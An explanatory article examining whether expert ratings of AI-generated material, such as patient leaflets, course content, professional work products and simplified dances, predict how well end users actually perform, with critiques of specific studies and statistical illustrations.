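# Do expert ratings of AI-generated outputs predict how well users perform with them?

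## What experts rate, what users achieve, and how each is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write patient leaflets, lessons, hints for students, business documents and personal advice. Before an organisation releases such material, it usually asks people who know the subject to judge it. An *expert rating* is the score or preference that an expert in the subject or in teaching gives an output, usually without watching anyone use it. The *end user* is the person the output is for, such as a patient, a student or a novice. A *user outcome* is anything researchers measure in end users after they use the output. One outcome is *performance*, which is how well they do a task as scored by something other than their own opinion. Others are how much they learned, how demanding the work felt and how confident they became.

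A clinic might have a chatbot-written leaflet on measuring blood pressure at home. Three nurses have rated it highly, but no patient has seen it, and the clinic has to judge whether patients will do well with it.

Each nurse scores the text at a desk by reading it and comparing it with what she knows and whatever criteria she has. To get a correct blood pressure reading from the same text, a patient has to open the leaflet, read enough of it, understand it, remember it some days later, and then follow it in a kitchen with a particular monitor. Any of these steps can fail, and the nurse observes none of them. She also already knows how to take blood pressure, so she can fill gaps in the text without noticing them. But she would catch a dangerous error that most patients would follow.

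If the clinic relies on the scores, it uses them as a *surrogate*, an easily obtained measure that replaces the outcome that matters. Whether this is justified depends partly on how people produce the scores.

### Scales, comparisons and rubrics

The most familiar instrument is the Likert scale, a short set of ordered options such as 1 for "very unclear" to 5 for "very clear". Leiker, Finnigan and colleagues (2023), in *Prototyping the use of Large Language Models (LLMs) for adult learning*, had five electrical engineers rate 20 elements of a course for accuracy and clarity on three-point scales. Such scores are easy to collect and average, but one rater's 4 may be another's 3, and scores for competent material tend to bunch near the top.

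Pairwise comparison avoids the problem of each rater scoring on a personal scale. The rater sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one or calls a tie. A system's score is the share of comparisons it wins. In a blind comparison, the rater does not know who or what produced each output. The score is only relative, so a leaflet can beat a worse one and still confuse its readers.

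A rubric is a fixed list of criteria and score levels. For health leaflets, a common one is the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool, or PEMAT, which the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality distributes. It has one set of items for *understandability*, whether people of varied backgrounds can take in and explain the main messages, and another for *actionability*, whether they can tell what to do. Both definitions are about readers, but the rater applies the items to the text. Each item gets 1 for "agree", 0 for "disagree" or "not applicable", and the score is

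(items marked "agree" ÷ applicable items) × 100%.

Evaluators usually treat 70% as a pass.

Suppose the clinic's leaflet reads, in full:

> **Checking your blood pressure at home.** Sit quietly for five minutes. Put the cuff on your bare upper arm. Press start and write down both numbers. Do this every morning for a week. Call us if your systolic reading is high.

A rater working through ten of the items might mark it like this:

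| Item, in shortened form | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Understandability* | | |
| Purpose is evident | 1 | The title gives it |
| Everyday language | 1 | Common words, with one exception |
| Medical terms defined | 0 | "Systolic" has no explanation |
| No calculations expected | 1 | The reader only writes numbers down |
| Logical order | 1 | The steps follow the task |
| Summary | n/a | Very short text |
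| *Actionability* | | |
| At least one clear action | 1 | Measuring, noting, calling |
| Speaks to the reader directly | 1 | "Your", "call us" |
| Explicit, manageable steps | 1 | One step to a sentence |
| Tangible tool, such as a checklist | 0 | No chart for the readings |

The leaflet scores 4 out of 5 (80%) for understandability and 3 out of 4 (75%) for actionability, so it passes on both. Yet a patient whose monitor shows 172 over 95 cannot tell from it whether to call, because it does not explain which number is systolic or where "high" begins. The leaflet loses one point for not defining "systolic", the same as for the missing chart, although the definition may determine whether the patient calls. A careful nurse might well notice the missing threshold, but her score would not reflect it because no item in the table covers it.

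### Patient leaflets that nobody tried on patients

Many evaluations of AI-written health material stop at this kind of score. In *Assessing the quality and readability of patient education materials on chemotherapy cardiotoxicity*, Stephenson-Moe, Behers and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots ten questions about heart damage from chemotherapy. Two of the authors then scored the answers with a shortened PEMAT. All four sets of answers passed on understandability, with a median of 91.7%, and three passed on actionability.

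The same team also ran readability formulas, which estimate difficulty from the length of words and sentences. The average was grade 13.7, which means some university education. On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where the target is 60 or more and anything under 30 suits a graduate, Meta AI's text scored 4.3. Yet the raters judged that all four texts used everyday language. The formulas are crude, and a word like "cardiotoxicity" raises the estimated difficulty however well the text explains it. But people who work in medicine are also poor judges of which words are unusual, and testing the texts on a few patients could have shown whether the language was too hard.

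Chandra, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Versus Professional Society Patient Education Materials*, covering 100 topics from four specialties. Two reviewers compared ChatGPT's text with the relevant professional society's leaflet without knowing which was which. The methods section does not give the reviewers' qualifications. ChatGPT's material scored higher for understandability on surgical topics, 93.3% against 85.4%, while the society's leaflets scored slightly higher on eye conditions, 92.6% against 90.4%. All four averages are far above the pass mark, so the sources differ by a few checklist items. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether such differences lead to better understanding or health.

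Patients did take part in *Artificial intelligence compared with human-derived patient educational materials on cirrhosis* (Pradhan, Fiedler and colleagues, 2024), a study of leaflets on cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver. Eight liver specialists and 14 patients or carers used PEMAT to score four chatbot leaflets and one human-written leaflet, again blind. For three of the chatbot leaflets, one group's median actionability score reached the pass mark and the other's did not. Google Bard's leaflet, for instance, got 80% from the patients and carers and 50% from the specialists. The groups were small and Pradhan and colleagues did not statistically compare their scores, but the gap shows why it matters who does the rating.

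The patients in that study were still raters. Their scores measure *perceived quality*, which is how good readers say an output is. Nobody asked them afterwards which symptoms of cirrhosis mean they should go to hospital.

### Agreement between raters

Researchers commonly defend ratings by showing that the raters agreed. The simplest figure is the percentage of cases in which two raters gave the same mark, and it can flatter. Two nurses who each pass 90% of leaflets, and who mark at random otherwise, will agree on 82% of them by luck (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

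κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If the nurses agree on 85% of leaflets and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between texts with the variation between raters. Kendall's W measures how similarly several raters rank the same items, on a scale from 0 to 1.

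Leiker and colleagues had five engineers rate a course that a design team had produced with a language model. The engineers agreed very closely, with a W of .93 for accuracy and .91 for clarity. Their average ratings were 86.3% for accuracy and 88.0% for clarity, compared with 91.3% and 82.3% for a conventionally produced course on a related subject. Neither difference was statistically significant. Leiker and colleagues concluded that a language model can help produce accurate and clear courses without loss of quality.

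The five engineers' judgement is good evidence about the course's accuracy. It is weaker evidence about clarity, because the course was for adult learners and no learner took it. The engineers' agreement shows that their ratings are *reliable*, meaning that another engineer would probably give similar ones. It doesn't show that the clarity ratings are *valid*, meaning that they capture what people take them to capture, which here is whether a beginner would find the course clear. All five engineers had a degree in the subject, and they averaged about ten years in the job. That shared experience could have led all of them to skip over a missing explanation, and their agreement would have been just as high.

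Disagreement among experts is more informative than agreement. If experts cannot agree on which of two outputs is better, a single expert's choice cannot reliably predict anything else.

### GDPval and blind comparison by professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a prominent benchmark from OpenAI, uses expert judgement much more thoroughly. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience helped assemble its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the work a professional produced in response. One accounting task, for example, concerns the profit and loss of a music tour.

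Other professionals from the same occupation graded a subset of 220 tasks. They received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products, and ranked the products. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each AI model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per model for each task. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model OpenAI tested in 2025, beat or tied the human product 47.6% of the time.

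Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the blinding was imperfect. Claude often wrote in the first person, OpenAI's models used many dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, so a grader could guess which model had produced an output. Experts agreed with one another in 71% of cases. The graders' reasons also show that a preference for one output over another can reflect very different strengths. Claude did especially well on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. A win for attractive slides adds as much to the score as a win for correct calculations, though the tour's manager would not value them equally.

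No client, manager or customer used any of the products. This matters less than it does for leaflets because much of this work goes to other professionals in practice, and a grader from the same occupation resembles those readers. The resemblance is weaker when the product is for a customer or patient.

Professionals' time is expensive, so there is constant pressure to replace expert raters with an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores outputs. OpenAI's own automated grader agreed with the experts in 66% of cases. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for all the GDPval comparisons in its main analysis. The model agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), which is close to the experts' agreement with one another, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere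 between about 55% and 84%. Using such a score to predict how well users will perform assumes both that the model's verdict matches the expert's and that the expert's verdict predicts the user's result. The second assumption has been tested even less than the first.

### What researchers measure on users

To find out whether the blood-pressure leaflet works, the clinic could begin with a *comprehension question*, such as "Your monitor shows 172 over 95. What do you do?" Such questions expose the gap that PEMAT missed. But their quality depends on who writes them, and a reader with the leaflet in hand can often answer an easy one by matching words. *Recall*, what the reader can report without the leaflet, is a harder test, but people can remember a sentence they never understood. Neither test shows whether the patient will follow the instructions, such as sitting still for five minutes before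 taking a reading.

The clinic could instead watch patients take a reading and record *errors* and *time to complete the task*. These measures come closest to what the clinic wants to know. It needs to consider them together, because a patient who skips the rest period makes an error but finishes sooner. The results describe performance on the task the researchers set up, in which the patient has a reason to try and someone is watching.

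For teaching material, the timing of the test matters as much as its content. A *delayed test*, given days or weeks later, measures what students have retained. A *transfer test* uses new material or takes the aid away to measure whether learning carries over. Without one of these tests, a researcher can mistake the tool's help for learning.

In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) measured how students performed with ChatGPT separately from how much they learned. Students with little or no Python experience spent 45 minutes on an introduction to the language, some with access to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and some without. Everyone took a 20-question test before the lesson and another afterwards, both without the chatbot. In the version where students could copy and paste, those with ChatGPT solved an average of 18.0 practice exercises, against 14.3 for the others. Their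 test scores improved by 5.0 questions, against 4.2 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Looking only at the practice exercises would have suggested a large benefit. Because the second test came straight after the lesson, it didn't measure what students still knew a month later.

Two other common measures are questionnaires. *Workload* is how demanding a user says a task was, and it is usually measured with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), developed in the 1980s. Users rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the original version, they also compare the six items in all 15 possible pairs and choose which item in each pair contributed more to the workload. Those choices determine how much weight each rating gets, though many researchers now use an unweighted average. The performance item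 records users' own judgment of how well they did, so it does not count as performance in the sense used here. A low workload score may mean that a leaflet is well written, or that a student relied on the chatbot instead of thinking.

*Self-efficacy* is a person's belief that they can do a given task. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they agree with a few statements, ideally about the specific task and both before and after they do it. The belief matters in practice because people who expect to fail often do not start, but it is weak evidence of whether they can do the task.

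### Feeling helped and being helped

Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting also asked their students to rate how much they thought they had learned, on a five-point scale. Among 176 students pooled from two experiments, those with access to ChatGPT rated their learning about a third of a point higher than students without access whose test scores had improved by the same amount. Ratings also rose with actual improvement, by about 0.15 points for each additional correct answer, so access to the chatbot raised them by roughly as much as two more correct answers. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the analysis was exploratory and the result only just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.044).

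The bias can mislead an evaluator because it favours the tool. In a comparison of lessons with and without a chatbot, a student survey could show a benefit even if a test shows none.

Expectations can shift users' opinions too, even when the tool stays the same. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six language models for three tasks: describing a picture so that an image generator could reproduce it, writing a message for a job application, and inventing funny acronyms. Before starting, each participant saw a page introducing the model. A third read a correct description, another third read that they had a stronger model than they really did, and the rest read that they had a weaker one.

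People who expected a strong model rated it as more useful and more intelligent before they began. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The quality of their work varied with the model's actual strength, and the description of the model had no detectable effect on it. Morabito and colleagues found no significant relation between performance and changes in people's opinions from the start to the end of the session. Those changes were related to whether the model had met expectations and how much the person's self-efficacy had risen. Self-efficacy, measured with eight statements before and after each task, was only weakly correlated with performance (0.21).

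Some of this contrast may come from the measurements. GPT-5 scored the participants' work, and its scores agreed only modestly with those of human raters, about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Noise in such scores can hide a real connection. The same people reported their opinions, expectations and confidence on forms in a single session, which tends to make such answers move together. The effect of the description on people's opinions does not depend on these measurement problems, because Morabito and colleagues assigned the descriptions at random.

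These ratings came from users, so they aren't direct evidence about experts. But an expert who knows that a text comes from a highly regarded model, or from any AI, could be influenced in the same way, which is a good reason for the blinding in GDPval.

### Experts who grade the user's work

When experts such as teachers, examiners or supervisors grade what people produce after using an AI tool, the grade is a user outcome, not an expert rating of AI output.

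In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025) asked 20 university students to write an essay on how the internet or the power grid works, spend up to ten minutes learning about the topic with either ChatGPT or Google, and write the essay again. Each student then repeated this with the other topic and the other tool. Two science teachers graded all 80 essays on seven criteria without knowing which tool the student had used, but nobody rated ChatGPT's answers.

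The grades teachers gave rose after students learned with either tool. Divekar and colleagues found that the final essays differed only in accuracy, where the ChatGPT essays averaged 4.08 out of 5 and the Google essays 3.6. This difference is tentative, because it was one of several comparisons and the test of all seven criteria together was not significant. With only 20 students, the study is also weak evidence that the tools had equal effects on the other criteria. Students could keep their notes open while writing, so the grades reflect both what they had learned and what they could put together from notes.

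The students typed longer and more varied requests into ChatGPT than into Google. Someone judging the tools by how engaged the students seemed would probably have expected a larger difference between the essays.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

Researchers who build programs that write text drew this distinction long before chatbots. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) credits Karen Sparck Jones and Julia Galliers with separating *intrinsic* evaluation, which judges a system's output by itself, from *extrinsic* evaluation, which tests the system's effect on its users, in 1996. The survey's example is a program that writes weather reports for an offshore oil platform. An intrinsic evaluation would check whether the reports are correct and readable, while an extrinsic one would test whether they help the crew make good decisions. Expert ratings of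 AI output and automatic scores are both intrinsic evaluations.

Extrinsic tests have a long history in this field. In 1999, Michael Young compared generated instructions by counting the mistakes people made when following them. According to *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), such tests are the most meaningful, but they are expensive and hard to run, and intrinsic evaluation has become increasingly dominant.

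*Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation* (Belz and Gatt, 2008) tested whether cheaper automatic measures could replace more expensive tests with users. Belz and Gatt took 15 systems that describe one object so that a reader can pick it out from a group. They scored each system with a range of automatic measures, most of which measure how closely its descriptions resemble human-written ones. They also had people read the descriptions and click on the matching picture, and recorded reading time, identification time and errors.

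Belz and Gatt found that none of the measures of human-likeness correlated with better results for readers. In the one significant correlation that they discuss, people took longer to read texts from systems that scored better on a measure called NIST. The study included no expert ratings, though people sometimes cite it as evidence against them. Similarity to a human text is a much poorer measure of quality than an expert's judgement of the text. The study also covered only fifteen systems. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate one could have gone undetected.

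The most ambitious extrinsic test of that period evaluated STOP, a program that used a smoker's answers to a four-page questionnaire to write a personal letter about giving up. Experts on smoking and on patient information had devised its phrases and rules with the developers. Lennox, Osman and colleagues (2001), in *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters*, randomly assigned 2,553 smokers in Aberdeen to three groups. One group got the tailored letter, and another got a standard letter, essentially what the program produced from a blank questionnaire. The third got only a note of thanks.

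Six months later, 154 people said they had stopped smoking. The researchers asked for saliva samples to check, and could confirm 89. By the confirmed count, 3.5% of the smokers with a tailored letter had quit, compared with 4.4% of those with the standard letter and 2.6% of those with neither. The difference between the two letters could be due to chance, so the trial does not show that tailoring did harm, but it also gave no sign that tailoring helped. Reiter, Robertson and Osman called the project a failure in the title of their 2003 paper about it, *Lessons from a failure*.

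In the follow-up, 64% of people sent the tailored letter remembered getting it, against 46% for the standard letter, and 29% had kept it, against 19%. Recall was a doubtful measure, though, because about a fifth of the people who had received no letter about stopping smoking also "remembered" one. The tailored-letter and standard-letter groups gave similar answers when Lennox and colleagues asked whether the letter had been useful or relevant.

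In *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System*, Reiter, Robertson and colleagues considered what might have gone wrong. One possibility is that a letter helps smokers because it comes from their doctor, and its content hardly matters. Another is that there was a problem with the experts' rules. These followed a well-established theory of how people change habits, so the program gave practical tips on how to stop only to the third or so of smokers it classed as ready for them. The standard letter gave tips to everyone, and the most common complaint about the content of the tailored letters was that they had too few tips.

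The trial took 20 months and cost about £75,000, which partly explains why few have repeated it. Reiter and colleagues also ran much cheaper tests in which smokers or domain experts read two letters and said which was better. Older people seemed to prefer a more formal style, for example, but the tests were too small to prove anything. Reiter and colleagues do not report whether the preferred letters got more smokers to quit.

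## A dance-teaching study that measured both

Few studies have collected both expert ratings and user outcomes for the same material. In one that did, *Make it Simple, Make it Dance*, Han, Eynizada and colleagues (2026) built two programs that simplify difficult dances for beginners. Professional choreographers rated the simplified dances, and novices tried to learn them. The choreographers rated one program's dances higher on two of three scales, but the novices did better with the other program's dances.

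Han and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, first asked what makes a dance hard. Half of the 30 beginners they surveyed named moving several body parts at once. They then met 30 choreographers from ten genres, in groups of three, and sorted the choreographers' answers into five sources of difficulty: unfamiliar footwork, too many movements in a few beats, turns, arms and legs that move independently, and left and right sides that do different things.

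The choreographers also simplified short dances themselves, producing 548 pairs of recordings, each with an original and an easier version about four and a half seconds long. The easier versions served as training material for one of the two programs and as the human standard for judging both.

### How the two programs simplify a dance

Both programs work on a digital skeleton, which records where the dancer's joints are in every frame of the video.

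The rule-based program starts by calculating five scores, one for each source of difficulty. The footwork score, for example, rises with the speed of the feet and with how often they touch or leave the floor. If a score is above a set limit, the program finds the stretch of the dance responsible and edits it. It slows down fast footwork, keeps the body facing one way during turns, and makes the right arm move in the same direction as the left. Where there is too much movement, or the arms and legs are hard to coordinate, it makes the movements smaller:

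new position = previous new position + k × (the joint's original step),

where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a hand that used to travel 60 centimetres travels 30 in the same time. The program then recalculates the score and keeps the edit only if the score has fallen. At the end it reattaches limbs that have drifted away from the body and smooths out sudden jumps.

A teacher can see what each rule does and switch it on or off, but the edits often change little. The score for too many movements averaged 18.7 for the originals, 17.1 for the choreographers' versions and 18.6 for the program's. In dances with turns, the program sometimes stretched or crossed the limbs unnaturally.

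The other program is a diffusion model, the type of generative AI behind many image generators. It extends *POPDG* (2024), a system that creates dances to fit a piece of music. During training, software adds random noise to a choreographer's simplified dance until it is unrecognisable, and the model learns to recover the dance from the noise, using the original dance and the music as guides. Given a new dance, the model starts from pure noise and turns it step by step into a simplified version. Han and colleagues also penalised the model during training for dances that scored high on the five measures of difficulty.

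The trained model can learn ways to simplify dances that nobody wrote down as rules, but it depends on its examples. These included 147 pairs for dances with too many movements and only 22 for dances in which left and right differ. Han and colleagues list this imbalance among the study's limitations.

### What the choreographers thought

Twenty other choreographers, who had taught for almost seven years on average, rated the results in an online survey. They watched 75 clips, which showed 25 dances in three versions each: one by the choreographers from the earlier sessions, one by the rule-based program and one by the trained model. They scored each clip from 1 to 7 on how natural the movement looked, how far it simplified the dance and how well it kept the original style. The survey took less than an hour, or under 50 seconds per clip.

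The human versions scored highest on all three scales. The rule-based program scored higher than the trained model on naturalness (5.67 against 5.54) and style (4.20 against 3.91), but lower on simplification (3.88 against 4.20).

These gaps between the programs are all statistically significant, but none is larger than a third of a point. Han and colleagues treated the 500 combinations of choreographer and dance as independent, even though one person's ratings tend to be similar. This can make a small difference look more certain than it is.

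It is also unclear what the simplification scale measured. Han and colleagues conclude from its ratings that neither program simplifies as aggressively as a human choreographer. But by their calculated scores, the trained model's dances were simpler than the human versions on four of the five sources of difficulty. For instance, the score for differences between left and right averaged 7.4 in the originals, 5.5 in the human versions and 3.2 in the model's. The model's training rewarded low scores, so its scores may make its dances seem easier than they are. Or the raters may have judged how well each version simplified the dance rather than how much. Han and colleagues call the same scale "simplification adequacy" in their abstract.

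### What the novices achieved

Eighteen novices, 15 of whom had no dance training, took part in the learner study. They formed three groups of six, one for each way of simplifying. Each person learned five short dances in both the original and the simplified version, and the order varied from dance to dance. They had five minutes per version, with a mirror and a phone to play the video. The videos showed moving skeletons, which some novices found hard to interpret.

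After each version, the novices rated their workload, their self-efficacy and the difficulty of the dance. A motion-tracking camera recorded them dancing, and Han and colleagues used the recordings to calculate a movement error. Their software aligns the novice's movements with a reference dance, allowing for slightly early or late timing, and adds up the distances between the two sets of poses.

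The table shows the choreographers' average ratings and the novices' average improvement from the original to the simplified version, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. For workload, movement error and difficulty, a reduction counts as an improvement.

| Measure | Human versions | Trained model | Rule-based program | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ratings by 20 choreographers* | | | | |
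| Naturalness | 5.74 | 5.54 | 5.67 | Human, rules, model |
| Style preservation | 5.14 | 3.91 | 4.20 | Human, rules, model |
| Simplification degree | 5.21 | 4.20 | 3.88 | Human, model, rules |
| *Improvement in 18 novices* | | | | |
| Workload | 20.9 (9.2 to 32.6) | 21.3 (13.1 to 29.5) | 9.1 (2.2 to 16.0) | Model, human, rules |
| Self-efficacy | 1.38 (0.66 to 2.09) | 0.60 (0.18 to 1.02) | 0.32 (0.03 to 0.60) | Human, model, rules |
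| Movement error | 38.1 (22.6 to 53.6) | 39.0 (21.5 to 56.5) | 14.0 (−4.3 to 32.4) | Model, human, rules |
| Perceived difficulty | 2.10 (1.34 to 2.86) | 1.53 (0.81 to 2.26) | 1.00 (0.01 to 1.99) | Human, model, rules |

The novices with the trained model improved more than those with the rule-based program on every measure. The difference was statistically significant for workload and movement error, but not for self-efficacy or perceived difficulty.

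Even the result for movement error is borderline. Han and colleagues give p = 0.030 for the comparison of all three groups, but their test statistic of 5.98 corresponds to about 0.05 by the usual approximation. In their tests within each group, they must have counted each person's dances as separate cases, because the statistic for the human versions is 318 and the highest possible value with six people is 21. If they did the same for movement error, the intervals they report for it may be too narrow.

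### Different expert scales give different predictions

The choreographers' ratings of style and naturalness favored the rule-based program, while their simplification ratings favored the trained model, with which the novices did better. The same people rated the same clips on all three scales. Averaging the scales would not have identified the better program for novices, because the rule-based program averaged 4.58 and the trained model 4.55.

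The simplification scale understandably came closest, since less demanding dances should lower workload, perceived difficulty and probably movement error, and raise confidence. None of these four outcomes measures whether what the novice learned was still recognisable as the original dance, which is what the style scale is about. A dance that consisted only of raising one arm would probably do very well on all four. In the earlier sessions, choreographers had warned that simplifying a genre's signature moves too much would destroy its identity. Their colleagues' low style ratings may therefore reflect a real loss that the learner study could not detect.

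The study is poor evidence that expert ratings in general fail to predict results, because all three scales correctly put the human versions ahead of the rules, and the only disagreement is over the order of the trained model and the rules. It is also weak evidence that ratings of simplification do predict results, because three methods can come in only six orders. If three scales ranked the methods independently and at random, there would be a 42% chance that at least one matched any given order.

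The outcomes do not always agree either. Before building the programs, Han and colleagues had tested the human versions on 16 other novices. In dances with difficult footwork, simplification clearly reduced movement error, but the drop in workload, from 66.7 to 60.3, could easily have been due to chance. An expert rating might therefore have predicted only one of these results well.

### Did the trained model match the choreographers?

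Han and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the near-identical improvements in movement error (39.0 and 38.1), writing that the trained model "delivers equivalent learning outcomes for novices" despite its lower ratings for naturalness and style. They suggest smooth movement and the degree of simplification matter more for learning than the style experts value.

The claim is based on one of four outcomes. Workload also improved about equally with the trained model and the human versions, but with the trained model, self-efficacy rose less than half as much and perceived difficulty fell less. These differences were not statistically significant, but with groups of six, that is only weak evidence that there was no real difference.

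Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a lack of significance does not show that two things are equal. To show equivalence, researchers first set the range of differences that would be too small to matter. They then check whether the data rule out anything larger, which in practice means that the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely within that range.

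Han and colleagues set no limits on how large a difference could be and still count as equivalence. By a rough calculation from their published intervals, the difference in movement-error improvement between the trained model and the human versions was 0.9 points, with a 90% interval from about −16 to 17. Calling the two equivalent would mean treating a difference of 17 points as negligible, when the entire improvement in the rule-based group was 14 points.

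These numbers also look unstable when compared with the earlier experiment on 16 novices. The human versions reduced movement error by 15.9 points in that experiment and by 38.1 in the later study. The dances may have been different, but this 22-point gap, for the same kind of simplification, is nearly as large as the 24-point gap between the human versions and the rules in the later study.

### Groups that started from different places

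Small groups also tend to differ before the comparison begins. Novices in the human-version group rated the workload of the original dances at 71.9 on average, compared with 66.2 in the trained-model group and 61.8 in the rule-based group. For the simplified dances, the averages were 51.0, 44.9 and 52.7, respectively.

Workload therefore fell by 11.8 points more with the human versions than with the rules, but 10.0 of those points arose because the two groups rated the originals differently. After simplification, their ratings were less than two points apart.

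Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, show why this is a problem. A group that happens to start with unusually high scores will tend to fall further even if the treatment does nothing, because extreme scores usually move back towards the average. They recommend comparing the final scores with a statistical adjustment for the starting scores:

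final score = a + b × starting score + c × group,

where c is the effect of interest. Comparing simple changes, as Han and colleagues did, is the same as assuming that b equals 1, which it rarely does. The ratings of the originals are not quite starting scores, since novices sometimes learned the original second, but the same reasoning applies.

If b is between 0 and 1, the human versions' workload advantage over the rules is between 1.7 and 11.8 points, and the trained model's is between 7.9 and 12.2 points. The trained model's advantage is therefore less sensitive to this problem, though still uncertain with so few people. Han and colleagues do not report each group's movement error on the originals, so readers cannot make the same check for the outcome behind their main claim.

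Two of the six novices in the rule-based group had dance training, one for three months and one for four, while nobody in the trained-model group had any. This may partly explain why the rule-based group found the originals less demanding and had less to gain. Han and colleagues balanced the groups by sex but do not say whether they otherwise assigned people at random.

### Doing well on an easier dance

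The word "learning" in the claim of equivalent learning outcomes is also doubtful. Han and colleagues write that the software compared each novice with "the ground truth", but they don't say which dance that was. It was most likely the version the novice had just practised. If so, a lower error on the simplified version means people made fewer or smaller mistakes on an easier dance. Some of the reduction may even be automatic, because if a simplified dance moves the arm 30 centimetres instead of 60, a novice who forgets to move it is half as far off.

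Elsewhere in the study, "ground truth" means the choreographers' simplified version. If the software compared everyone with that version, novices who had practised the original would have received higher error scores for dancing it correctly. Under either reading, the improvement doesn't show that simplification helped anyone learn the original.

The novices learned both versions, so their results could offer some evidence on whether practising the simplified dance makes the original easier. If it does, the difference between the two versions should have been smaller for novices who learned the simplified dance first. Han and colleagues found no effect of order, which they take as support for the view that the improvements came from the simplification itself. It also means there was no visible carry-over from the easier dance to the harder one, though with six people per group, a moderate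 carry-over could have gone unnoticed.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only short-term practice. They did not measure how well the novices remembered the simplified dances, how quickly they could move on to the originals, or whether their skills carried over to new choreography.

A transfer test would settle some of this. One group could practice the simplified version and then the original, while another practiced only the original for the same total time. Both groups would then perform the original.

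Results measured immediately after practice can be misleading. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles* compared practising a whole skill with practising it in parts, in physiotherapy and medical training. Whole practice led to better results immediately after training but worse results on a transfer test. But neither difference was statistically significant, and only one study had used a transfer test.

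## What it takes for ratings to predict results

The dance study compared three ways of simplifying dances, so it bears on whether the better-rated method gets better results. A teacher with two simplified versions of one dance wants to know which of those two will work, and the answer to that can be different. The clinic with the blood-pressure leaflet could ask three things about its nurses' ratings:

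- A chatbot has written two drafts, and the nurses prefer one. Will patients do better with that draft? This is a prediction at the *output level*.
- The clinic is choosing between two chatbots, and one has the higher average rating. Will patients do better, on average, with its leaflets? This is a prediction at the *system level*.
- The clinic changes its instructions to the chatbot, and the average rating goes up. Will patients' results go up too?

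### Ratings that rank the leaflets but not the systems

The numbers in this table are invented. Nurses rated four leaflets from each of two systems on a scale from 1 to 10, and patients then answered questions about what to do.

| | System A: rating | System A: correct answers | System B: rating | System B: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet 1 | 6 | 40% | 4 | 60% |
| Leaflet 2 | 7 | 45% | 5 | 65% |
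| Leaflet 3 | 8 | 50% | 6 | 70% |
| Leaflet 4 | 9 | 55% | 7 | 75% |
| Average | 7.5 | 47.5% | 5.5 | 67.5% |

Within each system, a one-point increase in the nurses' rating is associated with five more percentage points of correct answers. But system A has the higher average rating and much worse results. This could happen if system A writes long, thorough leaflets that nurses rate highly but patients give up on. Among leaflets of similar length, nurses would still rate the clearer ones higher.

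A researcher who pooled all eight leaflets would find a correlation of −0.22 and might conclude that nurses cannot judge leaflets. The opposite is also possible. Ratings of single leaflets may be mostly noise, but averaging over hundreds of leaflets cancels out the noise and may put the systems in the right order. Research on simplified text includes real cases in which the single-text and system levels disagree.

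Whether a rise in ratings predicts better or worse results depends on what caused it. Suppose the clinic uses system B and tells it to write more like system A. The average rating rises by two points, but correct answers fall by 20 percentage points. If the clinic had instead told system B to explain every medical term, ratings and results might both have risen.

### What a correlation is worth

Suppose that, across many leaflets, ratings and results each follow a bell curve and are related with a correlation of r, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. (Statisticians call this a bivariate normal model.) For two leaflets picked at random, the probability that the better-rated one also has the better result is

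P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. For r = 0.2, the arcsine is 0.201, so P = 0.5 + 0.201/3.142, or about 56%. For r = 0.5 it is 67%. A coin toss would get 50%.

The clinic might instead ask for ten drafts and use the one with the highest rating. Compared with picking a draft at random, its expected gain is

gain = 1.54 × r standard deviations of the outcome.

The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation here measures how much results vary between leaflets, not between patients. If it is 10 percentage points in the share of correct answers, the clinic gains about 3 points at r = 0.2 and almost 8 at r = 0.5. If all the drafts work about equally well, the clinic gains almost nothing, however well the nurses judge them.

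| Correlation r | Better-rated of two has the better result | Gain from the top-rated of ten, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 1.08 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 1.38 |

With a correlation of 0.5, which many researchers would call strong, the nurses are still wrong about one pair in three. A correlation of that size can still be useful to a clinic that makes hundreds of such choices. More drafts are a poor substitute for better ratings. With a hundred drafts, the multiplier rises only to 2.51, so the gain at r = 0.2 is 0.50, less than the clinic would get from ten drafts at r = 0.5.

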